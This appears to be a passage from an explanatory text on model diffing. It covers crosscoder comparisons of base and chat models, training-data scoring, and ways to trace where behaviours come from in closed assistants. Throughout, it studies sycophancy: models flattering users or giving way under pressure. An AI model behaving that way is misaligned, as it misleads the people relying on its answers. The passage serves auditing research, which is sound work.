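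To detect both problems, they scaled each supposedly chat-only feature by the factor $\beta$ that best fitted each model's activations. The ratio $\beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. In Gemma 2 2B, the standard method labelled 3,176 features chat-only, and most failed a version of this test. A crosscoder that limits the number of active features without penalising length largely avoided the artefacts.

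The features that survived responded to things like false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, and requests it would refuse. About 40 per cent were active mainly on the chat template's tokens. The researchers also ran the chat model on the base model's activations. Restoring the chat model's own activations at only the template tokens brought its predictions at least as close to normal as adding the most chat-specific half of the features did. Much of what tuning did to this model therefore depends on the template, and a test using prompts without the template would miss it.

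Crosscoders can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations. So the chat-specific refusal features in Gemma 2 2B don't contradict Kissane and colleagues' finding that the larger Gemma 2 9B already had a refusal mechanism before tuning. The crosscoder experiments also covered only one middle layer. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder missed held at least as much information about chat behaviour as the part it captured.

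Internal measurements can also be applied to training data. Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations associated with sycophantic answers, and used it to score samples of the training data. SFT and preference examples had similar average scores in two of the three families, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. They take this as evidence that SFT is the larger source of sycophancy. This evidence is weak because the number of examples doesn't measure their influence. Preference training acts on the difference between the chosen and the rejected response, and in all three families the chosen responses scored as more sycophantic.

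### When no base model is available

An open model of similar design may be a poor substitute for a closed assistant such as Claude Fable 5.2. Huang and Cai tested such substitutes by using them to predict on which questions a released model would change its answer under pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, the model's own checkpoint after DPO removed 85 per cent of the prediction error that remained after allowing for answers that change without pressure. The best of the other models tuned from the same base removed 19 per cent.

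An auditor might want to find the 20 per cent of questions on which Tülu 3 70B gives way most under pressure. A list drawn from its own DPO checkpoint was 90 per cent correct, and one from a sibling model was 50 per cent correct, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. Even a closely related model is a poor guide to the details, and an unrelated open model shares neither the base nor the tuning. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends feature comparison to models with different architectures, which widens the choice of models to compare, but the method still needs the weights of both.

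Experiments on open models can still show that a type of training can produce a behaviour. If SFT on cheerful dialogues makes several open base models flatter their users, SFT becomes a plausible but unproven cause of flattery in a closed assistant.

Experiments on the closed model can show whether the prompt contributes to a behaviour. One can remove the system prompt where the interface allows it, reword the request, or put the same facts in a different kind of document, as researchers did with the altered riddles. If the behaviour disappears, the prompt was part of the cause. If it persists, it probably comes from the weights, but this doesn't show whether pre-training or tuning put it there.

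The date a behaviour first appeared is weak evidence of its source. If the behaviour appears suddenly in a new version of an assistant, and the developer states that both versions share a base model, tuning or the system prompt is the likely source. The developer could settle most such questions by publishing the rate of the behaviour at each stage of training, with the prompts and controls, even without releasing the checkpoints.
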